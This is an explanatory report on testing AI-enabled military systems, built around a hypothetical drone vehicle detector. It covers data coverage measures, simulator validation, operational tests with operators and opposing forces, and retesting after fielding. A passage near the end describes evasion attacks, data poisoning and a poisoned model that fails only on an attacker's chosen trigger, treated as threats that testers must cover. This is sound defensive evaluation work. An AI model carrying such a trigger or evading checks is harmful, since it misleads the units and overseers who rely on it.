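None of these results covers fog, because CST contains no footage in bad weather. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) finds the same gap in other benchmarks for the task, even in their night videos. A developer could report excellent scores on all of these benchmarks without having tested the detector in fog.

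A change of viewpoint can also hurt performance. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of a decade's research, cites losses of 30 and 50 percent for two older detectors between ground-level photographs and aerial ones. People are tiny in aerial images, which makes the task harder, so part of the loss would remain even after training on such images. The cause of the loss doesn't matter for a critical operational issue, since the brigade gets no report either way, but developers need to know it to decide whether to collect more images or buy a better camera.

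More data from the new setting can recover some of the lost performance. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, used image-generating models to help vehicle detectors adapt to new regions. Their method improved a standard detection score by 4 to 23 percent over training on the original region alone. But after developers adapt a detector with images of a region, testers have to collect new images to evaluate it there.

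### Measuring what the data cover

DoD requires test agencies to define when their testing is adequate. It suggests judging the test data by measuring how much they differ from the training data and how closely they match the operational environment. Agencies could measure the match, for instance, by checking which combinations of features occur in the test data and in the environment.

Test data should be both relevant to the mission and different from the training data. For a system that will operate in a valley, photographs of vehicles on the seabed would be very different from the training data but useless as a test. Images of the valley taken on the same clear mornings as the training images would match part of the mission but test nothing new. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe a good test input as one that differs from the training examples, but not by too much.

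Engineers can put numbers on both ideas with *set difference combinatorial coverage*, which applies the logic of combinatorial test designs to data. They describe each image by factors such as light and weather, list the pairs of values that occur in each dataset, and calculate:

share missing = pairs in dataset T that are absent from dataset S ÷ all pairs in dataset T

Checking pairs of conditions reveals gaps that checking each condition separately would miss. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) gives the example of a vehicle simulation that includes snow under cloud and dry ground in sunshine, but never snow in sunshine.

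The drone's five factors have 67 pairs of values. Suppose the independent test images contain 60 of them, and 15 of those 60 never occur in the training images. If T is the test set and S is the training set, the result is 15 ÷ 60, so 25 percent of the test pairs are new to the model. If T is the mission and S is the test set, the result is 7 ÷ 67, so the test set lacks about 10 percent of the mission's pairs. The testers can look up those seven pairs and collect images of them.

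In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tried the measure on handwritten digits. They trained a model on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. Accuracy fell from 99 percent with no rotation to 44 percent at 45 degrees and 17 percent at 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and the image's position on a map that another neural network made by grouping similar images.

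At 45 degrees, the model correctly classified 49 percent of the images whose pairs all occurred in the training data, but only 18 percent of those with at least one new pair. The measure therefore identified the harder images, but it did not establish that the model was reliable on the others, since the model's accuracy had fallen by half even on those.

The measure was less good at predicting overall accuracy. The share of rotated pairs missing from the training data stayed between 5 and 10 percent at every angle, with no clear trend, while accuracy fell sharply. The reverse calculation, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images, rose from 0 to 28 percent as accuracy fell. That relationship disappeared when the researchers left out the map factor, because rotation hardly affects loops or ink.

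The satellite images of aircraft in California, by contrast, fit the more intuitive calculation. Kuhn, in *Assured Autonomy*, reports that 12 percent of the pairs in the northern images were missing from the southern ones, while 2 percent of the pairs in the southern images were missing from the northern ones. The southern model did worse after its move than the northern model did, even though it had learned from 21,151 images and the northern model from 10,849.

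These results justify using the measure to find gaps and choose new test images, but not a rule such as "90 percent coverage means the detector is ready". The calculation includes only the factors the team listed, so it omits a scratched lens unless someone lists scratches. It also counts a pair as present whether it occurs once or 50,000 times.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) addresses the question of frequency with a method based on the Good–Turing estimate. In its basic form, this statistical rule uses the share of observations that are the only one of their kind to estimate the chance that the next will be of a new kind. If scouts record 200 situations in the valley and 20 of them are the only one of their kind, the estimated chance that the next will be new is about one in ten. The estimate is useful for planning an independent dataset, provided that the enemy keeps behaving as it did while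 the scouts were watching.

### Live, virtual and constructive simulation

Military testers classify simulations by whether the people and equipment are real. In a *live* simulation, real people operate real equipment, as when a troop flies its drone against friendly trucks playing the enemy. In a *virtual* simulation, real people operate simulated equipment. For example, an operator might watch a computer-generated valley on the usual screen. In a *constructive* simulation, the people are simulated too, so the computer can run thousands of approaches without anyone at a screen. Testers often combine these types, for example by inserting simulated vehicles into the video from a real drone.

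A team can simulate scenes that would be too dangerous to stage, such as drivers speeding through a dark, foggy town full of civilians. DoD requires simulation for rare and dangerous conditions. The team can also make the simulated drone lose its data link or half its camera at the worst moment and see what happens without risking anyone.

Simulation is good at finding failures because it can run so many cases. The Department of Defense cites the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, which recommended running thousands of cases in simulation and then checking whether the extreme ones turn out the same way in the real world. If 400 of 20,000 simulated approaches fail, testers can examine what the 400 have in common. They can't conclude that the real failure rate is 2 percent, because the simulated rate depends on which approaches someone chose to run, and the simulator may be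 wrong.

Simulation can also help the team decide which conditions to test with its limited flying hours. Suppose the simulator predicts that, in fog, the troop will report over 90 percent of vehicles in time when visibility is above 600 metres, but only 30 percent when it is 400 metres. The team should then fly mostly in visibility between 400 and 600 metres, because a small prediction error there would most affect the rule for using the drone. It should also fly a few sorties in other visibilities, in case the reporting rate actually drops at 800 metres.

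### Checking a simulator against live results

A simulator needs three kinds of approval before testers rely on it. *Verification* checks that the programmers built what they intended to build. *Validation* checks that the simulator represents the real world well enough for its purpose. *Accreditation* is an official decision to accept it for a particular use. (Validation in this sense has nothing to do with the validation dataset.)

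Validation is most convincing when the team records the simulator's predictions for a set of live trials before flying them, so that nobody can adjust the simulator afterwards to match the results. The trials should cover the whole range of conditions. For example, the drone team might fly 50 trials in each of four conditions.

| Condition | Predicted reports in time | Live reports in time |
|---|---|---|
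| Clear day | 92% | 90% |
| Clear night | 82% | 78% |
| Foggy day | 74% | 72% |
| Foggy night | 70% | 40% |

On average, the simulator predicts 80 percent and the troop achieves 70. An official who saw only the averages might accept this gap without learning that almost all of it comes from foggy nights. The team should stop using the simulator for foggy nights until someone finds the fault, but can use it for the other three conditions. Even there, the agreement is only approximate, because chance alone can move the result of 50 trials by roughly 10 points.

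The team should also compare the intermediate steps. The simulated detector might find too many vehicles while the simulated operator reacts too slowly, and the two errors could cancel out. The prediction would then be right only for that operator and that feed.

More simulated runs cannot fix such errors. With 20,000 runs, the team would know the simulator's success rate on foggy nights to within about half a percentage point, but that rate would still be 70 percent when the troop's real rate was closer to 40 percent.

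Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, argue for combining evidence from models and tests that differ in fidelity, or how closely they represent the system and its surroundings. A team might run a crude simulator in every condition, a detailed one in fewer and live flights in fewer still, and use each to correct the lower-fidelity one before it. This works well when the lower-fidelity source's errors are similar across conditions. In the table, the simulator's predictions are 2 to 4 points too high in three conditions, so subtracting 3 points from its prediction for dusk would be reasonable, but the same correction would be badly wrong for a foggy night.

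Simulators are hardest to validate for the conditions in which testers most want to use them, such as those too dangerous to stage. The Department of Defense acknowledges that existing methods cannot validate a simulator for conditions with no live data if the system may behave very irregularly in them. Testers may therefore have no way to check the simulator's predictions for dangerous conditions. They can still use it to look for failures, but a simulated success is weak evidence that the system will work.

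### Why a learned model needs a different simulator

A flight simulator can have crude clouds and still train pilots well, because pilots know what a cloud is and ignore the missing detail. Crude clouds also don't affect traditional software that uses only altitude and speed as inputs. But a learned model may use image features that no person would notice. The Department of Defense warns that this makes validation especially difficult, because nobody knows in advance which details the simulator has to get right.

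Simulation can overstate or understate a detector's performance. If the simulated trucks have slightly sharper edges than their surroundings, the detector may rely on those edges and score much higher than it would on real trucks. If the simulated fog has a texture that real fog lacks, the detector may fail in the simulator but work in real fog. The risk grows when developers train the model with the same simulator that testers use, because the model can then learn the simulator's peculiarities. Small errors in the timing of the sensor data can also change the result. The department considers a simulation most faithful when it runs the system's actual software in real time, which the government can do only if it has bought the rights to the software.

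In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian, Truong and colleagues scanned a laboratory, built a virtual copy of it and tested nine navigation models both in the copy and on a real robot. The correlation between success in the simulator and success in the real room was only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect. The models had learned to take shortcuts by sliding along the virtual walls after a collision, but the real robot got stuck when it hit a wall.

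After the researchers changed the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. So a simulator can become a good guide to which model is better once someone has compared it with reality and fixed the flaw. But the researchers tested only nine models in one laboratory, so testers would need new trials in other rooms before trusting the improved settings there. On the X-62A's first AI flights, the gap between simulation and reality was smaller.

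### The F-35's simulated missions

Simulation supplied a major part of the F-35 fighter's initial operational test. In September 2023, pilots completed 64 scored missions in the Joint Simulation Environment, a government facility at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. In simulated cockpits, they fought dense, modern air defences and enemy aircraft that no American test range could reproduce. The missions completed the test, which had begun with open-air flights in 2018. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

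The simulator took years longer to build and validate than planned, which delayed the production decision. Other programmes that expect simulation to be quick could face similar delays. Waiting for the simulator was also a sign of a sound process, because officials could have dropped the hardest scenarios and declared the test complete.

Pilots made the tactical decisions in this test, so it was not a test of AI. The simulator had to be realistic enough for the pilots and for the aircraft's conventional software. The case shows that simulated missions can count in an operational test when they supplement live ones and testers have checked the simulator. But the same simulator might not be realistic enough for a learned model that flew the aircraft itself.

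### From the detector to the mission

For the drone, testers can use held-out images to measure how often the detector finds vehicles in each condition and how many false alerts it raises. They can then send alerts to real operators at the measured rates in a virtual simulation to see how many feeds the operators can handle. If the detector misses most vehicles in held-out images of fog, the agency has good reason to expect trouble with the critical operational issue before any flight test. A high score is less informative, because the troop can still fail for reasons unrelated to the detector.

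The stored images also leave out the crew's influence on what the camera records, because whoever collected them chose the height, angle and route. In the field, a tired operator may fly too high, point the camera at the wrong road or bring the drone home early because the battery is low, so the detector receives different images from those in the dataset. A virtual simulation can include some of these choices, but the operator knows that nobody will die if a report is late, and the simulated enemy is limited to tricks its programmers thought of. The law's exclusion of tests based only on models or documents therefore makes practical sense for AI-enabled systems too. To find out whether the brigade gets its ten minutes' warning, testers have to send a troop into a real valley against people trying to cross it unseen.

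## Operational tests with representative users and adversaries

The operational test of the drone needs a scout troop to use it, a valley, and a second group of soldiers with orders to drive through the valley without being reported. For several weeks, testers have to keep the system, its users and the enemy realistic, and record enough data to explain every missed vehicle.

### Running the test

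Before the first mission, the test agency holds a readiness review to check that the system it will test is the one units will receive. For an AI-enabled system, the agency also has to check the model. Developers often compress or convert a trained model to run on a small computer, and DoD wants evaluators to consider how this affects performance. Testers should therefore fly the compressed model and record its version on every flight. Test plans must also state when and how often developers train the models, including during the test. If the detector kept learning from each day's video, the troop would be flying a different model in the third week than in the first.

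Programmes sometimes change the system during operational testing. DOT&E reports that the Navy released two software updates during the initial operational test of an infrared sensor pod for its F/A-18 fighter. The average time between failures rose from 4 hours to 12, still far below the required 40. The updates improved the pod, but the data collected before them no longer describe the version that squadrons will use.

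Typical users include maintainers as well as operators, as the same test shows. The developmental and operational squadrons had to share the few available pods, which contractor staff maintained, so DOT&E could not judge how well the Navy's own maintainers would do the job. For the drone, the agency takes three crews from an ordinary troop, enough that one gifted operator can't decide the result. It gives them the standard course and excludes anyone who helped to design the screen.

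Each crew has orders to watch part of the valley for eight hours and report what appears. The testers observe without coaching, and nobody tells the crew how many vehicles to expect. Hours may pass before the first one arrives.

The opposing force tries to get its vehicles through unreported. With complete freedom, its commander might send every vehicle on the darkest nights and ruin the sampling plan, so the testers fix the terrain, the hours and the number of vehicles. The commander chooses the routes, spacing, camouflage and decoys, and on some missions may jam the video link. An observer logs each choice.

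Besides the tracker data and the radio log, the testers save a copy of the operator's screen. All the clocks must be synchronized, since an error of two minutes could make a late report appear timely. DOT&E reports that the Army collected similar data when it tested a radar warning receiver on Apache helicopters. Operational crews flew against simulated threats on a test range and near Los Angeles, which has a complex mix of radio signals, and the Army measured how long pilots took to respond to an alert. The success of the drone's mission can also depend on the time between the machine's alert and the human's action.

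Equipment failures can leave large gaps in the data. In a 2024 demonstration of a new Army air defence launcher, soldiers completed only 22 of 52 planned reloads because the reloading vehicles broke down. A simulation was supposed to supply many more engagements, but it failed to model the missile's flight in most of them. DOT&E had to judge effectiveness from two live missile tests, which showed only that soldiers could defeat some of the intended threats.

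After the missions, a scoring board applies rules that the agency wrote beforehand. In the drone test, a truck that breaks down before it comes within ten minutes of the brigade does not count. A report that places a vehicle on the wrong road counts as a miss, because the brigade would have looked in the wrong place. If the brigade's own radio fails, the vehicle still counts as unreported, but the board attributes the failure to the radio. The developer can help explain the logs but should have no vote, since a few such rulings could change the result of the test.

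### An answer with limits

In this hypothetical test, the crews fly 38 missions with ten vehicles in each. The brigade needs timely reports on at least 75 percent of vehicles in every condition that matters.

The concept of employment limits each operator to two feeds over a town. On eight town missions, the testers declare one of the two operators a casualty to see what the troop leader does. Each time, he gives the remaining operator all four feeds, because he doesn't want to leave any roads unwatched.

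| Conditions | Missions | Flagged in time by the detector | Reported in time by the troop | False reports per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert by day, four feeds per operator | 8 | 78 of 80 (98%) | 75 of 80 (94%) | 1 |
| Town by day, two feeds | 8 | 77 of 80 (96%) | 74 of 80 (93%) | 2 |
| Farmland at night, two feeds | 8 | 74 of 80 (93%) | 66 of 80 (83%) | 2 |
| Town by day, four feeds | 8 | 76 of 80 (95%) | 38 of 80 (48%) | 11 |
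| Town by day, two feeds, link jammed | 4 | 18 of 40 (45%) | 15 of 40 (38%) | 1 |
| Farmland in fog, two feeds | 2 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0 |

Over the town, the detector does about equally well with two feeds and with four, but the troop does worse with four. With four feeds, the troop failed to report 38 vehicles in time, although the detector had flagged them early enough. According to the radio log, the troop reported 29 of them late and never reported the other 9. A better detector would hardly help, because the current one already flags 95 percent of the vehicles.

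With the within-sortie correlation of 0.2 from the sampling example, 80 vehicles count as only about 29 independent trials. The lower confidence bound is then about 79 percent for the town with two feeds, which is above the brigade's standard. For farmland at night, the bound is about 67 percent, so the true rate there could be below the standard even though the measured rate is 83 percent.

The agency can now answer the critical operational issue, "Can the unit find and report enemy vehicles in time for the commander to act?" The unit can do so over desert by day, and over towns by day if each operator watches no more than two feeds. It probably can over farmland at night, but the test was too small to be sure. It cannot over towns when each operator watches four feeds, or anywhere when the enemy jams the link. Two missions are too few to measure the rate in fog, but the results were poor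 enough that the brigade should plan another way to watch the valley.

The brigade therefore needs either a spare operator for towns or an order requiring the troop leader to leave some roads unwatched and to say so. The eight casualty missions show that a rule in the manual will not be enough.

DOT&E gives split answers like this in practice. It judged new billing software in the military's electronic health record partially effective for registering patients, documenting care and assigning medical codes, but not effective for the end-to-end billing process. Front-desk staff could register patients but did not capture all the insurance details, so others had to correct the claims by hand. DOT&E does not mention AI in that case, but as with the drone, users could do most of the separate tasks and the whole sequence still failed.

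### Measuring the operator

The radio log shows that reports were late, but testers need other measures to find out why. An obvious one is workload, which DoD lists among the measures for AI-enabled systems but defines as how much work the system can handle. A test agency that followed this definition literally could load the software to its limit without checking whether the operator was exhausted.

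Operators can rate their own mental effort after each mission. DOT&E says surveys are often the only way to evaluate workload, fatigue, frustration and usability, and it wants testers to design them scientifically. If operators in the drone test rated their effort high with four feeds and moderate with two, that would support the view that overload caused the delays. To assess usability, testers can also count how often operators open the wrong feed or search for a button.

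Surveys are a poor way to measure *situation awareness*, which is a person's understanding of what is happening around them and what will happen next. Green, Armstrong and Mantua recommend Mica Endsley's three-level model in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023). At the first level, a drone operator notices three trucks. At the second, he understands that they form a column heading for the brigade. At the third, he predicts that they will arrive in 14 minutes. An operator may notice every truck and still report too late because he misjudged their speed.

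A popular questionnaire, the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, predicts mission performance only weakly. Critics say it mostly measures workload, and one meta-analysis found that it does not predict how people score on objective questions about their situation. This may be because someone who has missed a truck, for example, doesn't know there is anything to be unsure about.

Objective questions work better. In one method, testers freeze a simulation at a random moment, hide the screens and ask, for example, how many vehicles are on the northern road. In another, testers wait until the operator has a quiet moment to ask a question, then time the correct answers. Green and colleagues cite meta-analyses that found both methods reliable and about equally good at predicting performance. But testers can't freeze a live field test, and the questions interrupt the work that an operational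 test is meant to observe. Green and colleagues therefore suggest separate exercises of less than a day, with some of the participants, in a simulator or a more controlled field trial. Testers also have to interview experts beforehand to learn what an operator in that job needs to know.

Green and colleagues also propose a less disruptive method based on the reports soldiers already send. Commanders list the essential facts they want from the field, so testers can measure what share of the known facts a unit reported, how accurately and how fast. This suits the drone well, but nobody has validated it yet. One weakness is that an operator who saw the column but couldn't get through on the radio would seem unaware of it. The researchers themselves warn against inferring awareness from performance alone.

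Operators' awareness of the situation matters more as machines take over more of the work. Green and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Endsley in 1995, in which people understood the situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none. The experiment did not involve a modern learned model, but a drone operator who only accepts or rejects alerts faces a similar risk.

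Testers can also compare operators' trust in the detector with its actual reliability by asking them before each mission what share of vehicles it will flag. Suppose their average guess is 90 percent for the town and 85 percent for fog. The guess for the town is close to the measured 96 percent, but the guess for fog is 45 points above the measured 40 percent. An overall trust score would hide this difference. Operator training should therefore include recordings of the detector failing in fog.

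The last question is whether operators notice the machine's errors and recover from them. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, a summary of an expert session at an international summit in Seoul, point out that many systems depend on a person to fix the machine's mistakes, but that testers rarely check whether this happens. People can also overrule a machine that was right. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the operator wrongly overrules a share *o* of its correct outputs and fixes a share *f* of its errors, then:

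share of correct results = a × (1 − o) + (1 − a) × f

In an example from Helmer and colleagues, an AI that is 95 percent reliable but makes errors that are hard for people to repair may perform worse in practice than one that is 90 percent reliable and works better with its user. To illustrate with invented numbers, if users of the first system fix 10 percent of its errors and overrule 4 percent of its correct outputs, the system and its users together are right about 92 percent of the time. If users of the second system fix 70 percent of its errors and overrule only 1 percent of its correct outputs, they are right about 96 percent of the time, so an official who compared the two models without their users would buy the worse system.

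### Thousands of images, dozens of missions

Testers can run the detector on 20,000 stored vehicle images overnight, but the 38 missions take 19 days at two a day. Helmer and colleagues write that AI tests often need huge numbers of cases, and they call this kind of scaling "fundamentally incompatible with human users" because most systems will have tens of human participants at best.

The mismatch matters most for rare faults. If the detector puts one vehicle in a thousand on the wrong road, the stored images will contain about 20 examples. The field test, with 380 vehicles, has a 32 percent chance of including at least one. To see 20 operators deal with the fault in the field, testers would need about 20,000 vehicles, or 2,000 missions, which would take more than five years at one mission a day.

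One remedy is to cause the fault on purpose, for example by moving the marker for a few chosen vehicles, and see whether the operator notices. But if one marker in ten is wrong during the test, operators will learn to check every marker, and the test will overstate how often they would catch an error that occurs once in a thousand. Testers can limit this effect by planting very few faults, or by planting them only in the last missions, but then they get fewer observations.

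Testers can also have every crew work in every condition and compare each crew's results with its own, so that differences in skill between crews do less to obscure the effect of four feeds. However, crews improve with practice and tire over the weeks, so the testers must vary the order of the conditions. That is difficult when part of the schedule depends on the weather.

Another approach is to predict mission results from stored images and simulator sessions, then use field missions to check the prediction. This uses scarce missions well, but it requires building a realistic simulator, and operators may be more alert in a short simulator session than on a long night watch.

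Replacing the operators with software would remove the limit on numbers, but Helmer and colleagues say that nobody has a validated way to simulate human operators yet. A simulated operator that always takes 15 seconds per alert would never start accepting alerts without opening them, as the real one did in the early trials. Helmer and colleagues recommend starting human tests earlier and continuing them throughout the system's life. This would yield more data but take up more of the soldiers' time, and much of the data would come from versions of the system that have since changed.

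Even with these remedies, a few dozen missions can reveal only large effects from the people involved. The drone test can easily detect a fall from 93 to 48 percent but would probably miss one from 93 to 88 percent.

### The enemy as a condition

A capable enemy can create situations that never occur naturally, so testers cannot find them by sampling weather and terrain. Testers should therefore treat the enemy's skill, equipment and knowledge of the system as test conditions and report them with the results.

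DoD requires live fire testing of AI-enabled systems to include attacks on the AI. These attacks include *evasion*, where an opponent deceives a system into giving wrong results, and *data poisoning*, where someone tampers with the data used to train or check the system. Testers must consider the data, the model and the sensors as possible targets.

The test should include the sensors because the detector depends on what the camera and video link deliver. In the drone test, jamming cut timely detection over the town from 96 to 45 percent, although the model had not changed. Attacks on data are harder to find in the field. A poisoned model may work normally and fail only when it meets something the attacker chose in advance, so testers also need to check where the training data came from and who could alter them. If an attacker has tampered with the test data too, the scores may be wrong.

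The easiest attack may be to waste the operator's time, which requires no knowledge of neural networks. If the opposing force sets out enough decoys to cause 120 extra false alerts an hour, an operator who needs 15 seconds for each one loses half the hour.

An opposing force also learns during the test, as the Marines who evaded the Squad X sensor did in a single day. In the four jammed missions, the troop reported 7, 4, 3 and then 1 of the ten vehicles in time, because the opposing force worked out when to switch the jammer on. The 38 percent average is therefore too optimistic a forecast against a practised enemy. But four missions is a small sample, and the troop might also learn to respond. Testers could check this by running more missions with a fresh opposing force and then letting both sides practise.

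A system can be useful without resisting every attack. Testers should record whether the crew noticed the jamming, how soon it told the brigade that it could no longer watch the valley, and whether it switched to binoculars. The brigade can rely much more safely on a troop that reports within two minutes that it can't see the valley than on one that keeps reporting that the valley is empty.

Realistic opposing forces are expensive, and the Pentagon doesn't have enough of them. DOT&E asks for more jammers and other radio emitters to imitate a modern battlefield, and says that its cyber test teams need more expertise in AI. Safety rules can restrict a test, and some networks are off-limits to cyber testers. If the drone did well against an opposing force with no jammer, the agency could report only that it works without jamming.

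### Programmes in the 2025 annual report

In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E was able to judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems. It rated four effective, four partially effective and three not effective. Over the previous nine years it had rated 53 percent of systems effective, but 11 systems are too few to show a decline. DOT&E judged the testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations. The problems in the other ten included test systems that differed from the fielded version and a lack of operational testing before early fielding.

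Many programmes in the report involve automated decision aids, command software or substantial autonomy. Four are especially relevant to the drone test, but DOT&E does not isolate AI's contribution in any of them.

The testing of Cloud-Based Command and Control, software for American and Canadian air defence centres, comes closest to a full test of a decision aid. The software merges data into a single picture of the airspace and offers "automated decision aids". The Air Force tested eight releases in developmental events starting in June 2023, with operational testers watching. The Air Force's operational test agency assessed the ninth release in September 2025, about a year later than planned because the software had been immature.

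DOT&E judged this assessment adequate for its two purposes, informing the commands' decision on whether to accept the software and showing how ready it was for its initial operational test. It left its findings on effectiveness, suitability and survivability for a separate report due in early 2026. The annual report does not specify whether the decision aids use AI. It also does not describe the scenarios, the air traffic or the operators' workload, so readers cannot tell whether the aids led to better decisions.

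The test of the Space Force's ATLAS software, which helps operators track objects in orbit, had several of the features that the drone test needs. The software stayed the same before and throughout the test. Trained operators ran it at normal staffing levels and reported their workload as they completed tasks. But the Space Force narrowed the test because none of the planned capabilities was complete. An adversarial cyber test also went ahead under a plan that DOT&E had not approved. DOT&E had found shortcomings in the first draft and received no revised version.

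DOT&E concluded that the Space Force's command system was making progress towards effectiveness and suitability, but that ATLAS, as tested, still lacked functions it needed to replace an older system. The Space Force accepted ATLAS for operations in September 2025, after upgrades and a trial period, but was not yet ready to retire the old system. DOT&E does not mention AI in ATLAS, so the test is useful here mainly as an example of test method.

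The MQ-25 Stingray is an uncrewed aircraft that will refuel Navy fighters from a carrier. In 2022, the Navy decided to base an early assessment of it on flights that a Boeing-owned prototype had made between 2019 and 2021. DOT&E considered this inadequate for the decision on initial production. The prototype was not representative of the Navy's version. It had a different internal structure, fuel system and communications, and Boeing flew it from its own ground station instead of the one the fleet will use. DOT&E had also not observed the flights. The Navy received its first test aircraft in May 2025, and DOT&E wants an assessment that includes flights from a carrier. At the time of the report, DOT&E had approved no operational test plan and had too little data to reach a verdict.

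The Army's Air Launched Effects programme most resembles the drone in the valley. These small aircraft, launched from other aircraft, are meant to find, identify and report threats, act as decoys or attack, alone or in a swarm. They are supposed to divide tasks among themselves and carry out missions without direct operator intervention. The Army scheduled an operational demonstration for the summer of 2024 but cancelled it because the technology was immature.

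In July 2025, the Army moved the effort to the pathway for urgent needs, and DOT&E removed it from oversight. The Army plans to issue systems to units, then improve and reissue them, through fiscal year 2027. Soldiers may therefore use the systems before anyone publishes conclusions from an operational test.

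## Evidence from systems in service, and how long an answer lasts

When the Army issues its air-launched drones to units, improves them and issues them again, soldiers will be flying a version that differs from any tested earlier. Systems that nobody deliberately changes also go out of date, because the weather, the enemy and the unit's habits change. An answer to a critical operational issue is therefore valid only for a limited time, and someone has to notice when it no longer holds.

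### Why an answer expires

In the valley, the test agency found that a troop could report vehicles in time over desert by day, and over towns by day if each operator watched no more than two feeds. Either finding might not hold for a new version of the model. When developers retrain the detector to recognise a new type of truck, they change the whole model, and it may then miss trucks it used to find. Even if the model stays the same, a new camera or season changes the images it receives. Vehicles that stood out against dry grass in August may be hard to pick out under snow in January.

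The enemy also changes. In the jammed missions, the opposing force learned when to switch the jammer on in only four attempts, and a real enemy has months to learn.

The unit may also put the system to a new use. For example, the brigade might start aiming artillery at the positions the drone reports. The scoring board had checked only whether each report named the right road, so a report that was 200 metres out could still count as a success, even though the same error could be disastrous when aiming artillery.

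When the programme orders a new model or camera, it can include a retest in the order. No order exists to trigger a retest when the system meets snow, new enemy tactics or new uses, so someone has to watch for these changes.

### The official remedies

DoD requires operational testing of AI-enabled systems to continue after fielding and to keep pace with the model's development. DoD Manual 5000.101 requires the programme manager to set the criteria that trigger renewed testing. The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring the system in service and list the measures that testers must re-evaluate as the system and the threat change, for instance when the system gets new sensors or data feeds. DoD gives no thresholds, so each programme has to decide how large a change justifies a retest.

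Monitoring can track *data drift*, a change in the inputs that reach the model. Software can compare the brightness, sharpness and object sizes in this week's video with those in the video from the operational test. This is inexpensive and doesn't require knowing where the enemy really was. But these statistics can shift while the detector still works well, and they can miss changes that do affect it. For example, the enemy can hang nets over its trucks without changing the average brightness of the video.

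A more direct check uses vehicles whose positions the brigade already knows. Suppose the brigade sends 20 friendly trucks through a town each month without telling the crews, spread over enough days that the results are close to independent. It orders a retest whenever the troop reports 16 or fewer in time. If the true rate is still 93 percent, as in the operational test, this rule will raise a false alarm about once in 21 months. The rule has a 77 percent chance of catching a fall to 75 percent in the first month, but only a 35 percent chance of catching a fall to 85 percent.

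After a change, testers run *regression tests*, which repeat earlier tests to check whether anything that used to work has broken. DoD wants testers to automate these as far as possible, but the operators' part of the test still requires people and takes weeks.

If a fielded system performs badly, DoD wants units to be able to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Such a *rollback* succeeds only if the earlier version is still compatible with everything it has to work with.

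*Staged fielding* means giving a new version to a few units first. Richard and colleagues list it as a way to gather evidence after deployment. It limits the damage from a bad update, but a small first stage will probably miss rare faults. If a fault shuts down the drone on one flight in 500, a single troop making 120 flights in a month has a 21 percent chance of seeing it. Ten troops making 1,200 flights between them have a 91 percent chance. A programme that widens the release after one troop has flown for a month without faults has ruled out only the common ones.

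### A new camera for the drone

Suppose the programme replaces the drone's camera a year after the operational test. The new camera has a wider view, takes sharper pictures and sends more data over the video link. The detector and the screen stay the same. Repeating all 38 missions would take another 19 days of flying, and the brigade would learn nothing from some of them.

Stored images can't show whether the new camera changes the detector's performance, because they all came from the old camera. The testers therefore mount both cameras on one drone, film the same 200 vehicles in each of three settings, and run the detector on both sets of video. Over the desert and the town by day, it finds nearly the same number of vehicles with either camera. Over farmland at night, it finds 178 with the old camera and 156 with the new one. It finds 28 vehicles only with the old camera and 6 only with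 the new one, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The new camera's night images are grainier, and the detector's training images had no such grain.

The wider view also increases false alerts. Over the town, it takes in more sheds and parked cars, and false alerts rise from 60 to 100 an hour on each feed. Each alert takes 15 seconds to check, so an operator with two feeds now spends 50 minutes of every hour checking them, up from 30. Over the desert, false alerts rise from 5 to 8 an hour on each feed, which takes an operator with four feeds only 8 minutes of every hour to check.

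| Condition | Answer with the old camera | Effect of the new camera | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert by day, four feeds | Yes (94%) | Same recall, few false alerts | Two missions as a check |
| Town by day, two feeds | Yes (93%) | Same recall, many more false alerts | All eight missions again |
| Farmland at night, two feeds | Probably (83%) | Lower recall | Fix the model, then fly more than eight missions |
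| Town by day, four feeds | No (48%) | Many more false alerts | No missions; the two-feed limit stays |
| Town by day, two feeds, link jammed | No (38%) | More data on the link | A few missions with weaker jamming |
| Farmland in fog, two feeds | No (35%) | Unknown | No missions unless the brigade wants to rely on the drone in fog |

The test in the town with two feeds needs a full rerun even though the detector performs as well as before, because the earlier "yes" depended on the operator having time to spare. An old "no" can usually stay in force without new flights, since at worst the brigade goes without a capability it might now have. Jamming is an exception because the heavier video stream might break up under a weak jammer that the old link would have survived, so the "no" may now apply to more situations.

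If the developers retrain the model on night images from the new camera, they may also change how it performs by day. The testers can run regression tests on the new camera's daytime video and fly extra missions where the results differ. Meanwhile, the brigade could keep some old cameras for night work. Going back to an earlier model wouldn't help, because no earlier model has worked with the new camera.

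### What service records can show

Suppose 30 troops each make four flights a day. In 200 days they make 24,000 flights, in whatever weather occurs and against a real enemy. Records of that many flights can include an error the field test would probably have missed, such as the one report in a thousand that puts a vehicle on the wrong road. If the troops report 50,000 vehicles, about 50 reports will contain that error, and a patrol will eventually find no vehicle on the road where one was reported.

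Service records are especially good evidence of suitability, because a maintainer can tell that a drone has broken down without knowing anything about the enemy. DOT&E plans to work with industry to build diagnostics into software, according to its report for fiscal year 2025, so that programmes can find and fix operational problems early.

Effectiveness is harder to judge because the true outcome is often unknown. Suppose a troop reports 900 vehicles over a season. Patrols confirm 600, find nothing in 60 cases and never check the other 240. The share of correct reports then lies somewhere between 67 and 93 percent. Nobody can calculate the share of enemy vehicles that the troop reported, because enemy vehicles carry no trackers. The operator's decisions can't be used as the true outcomes either, because if an operator accepts every alert, the log will record every alert as correct.

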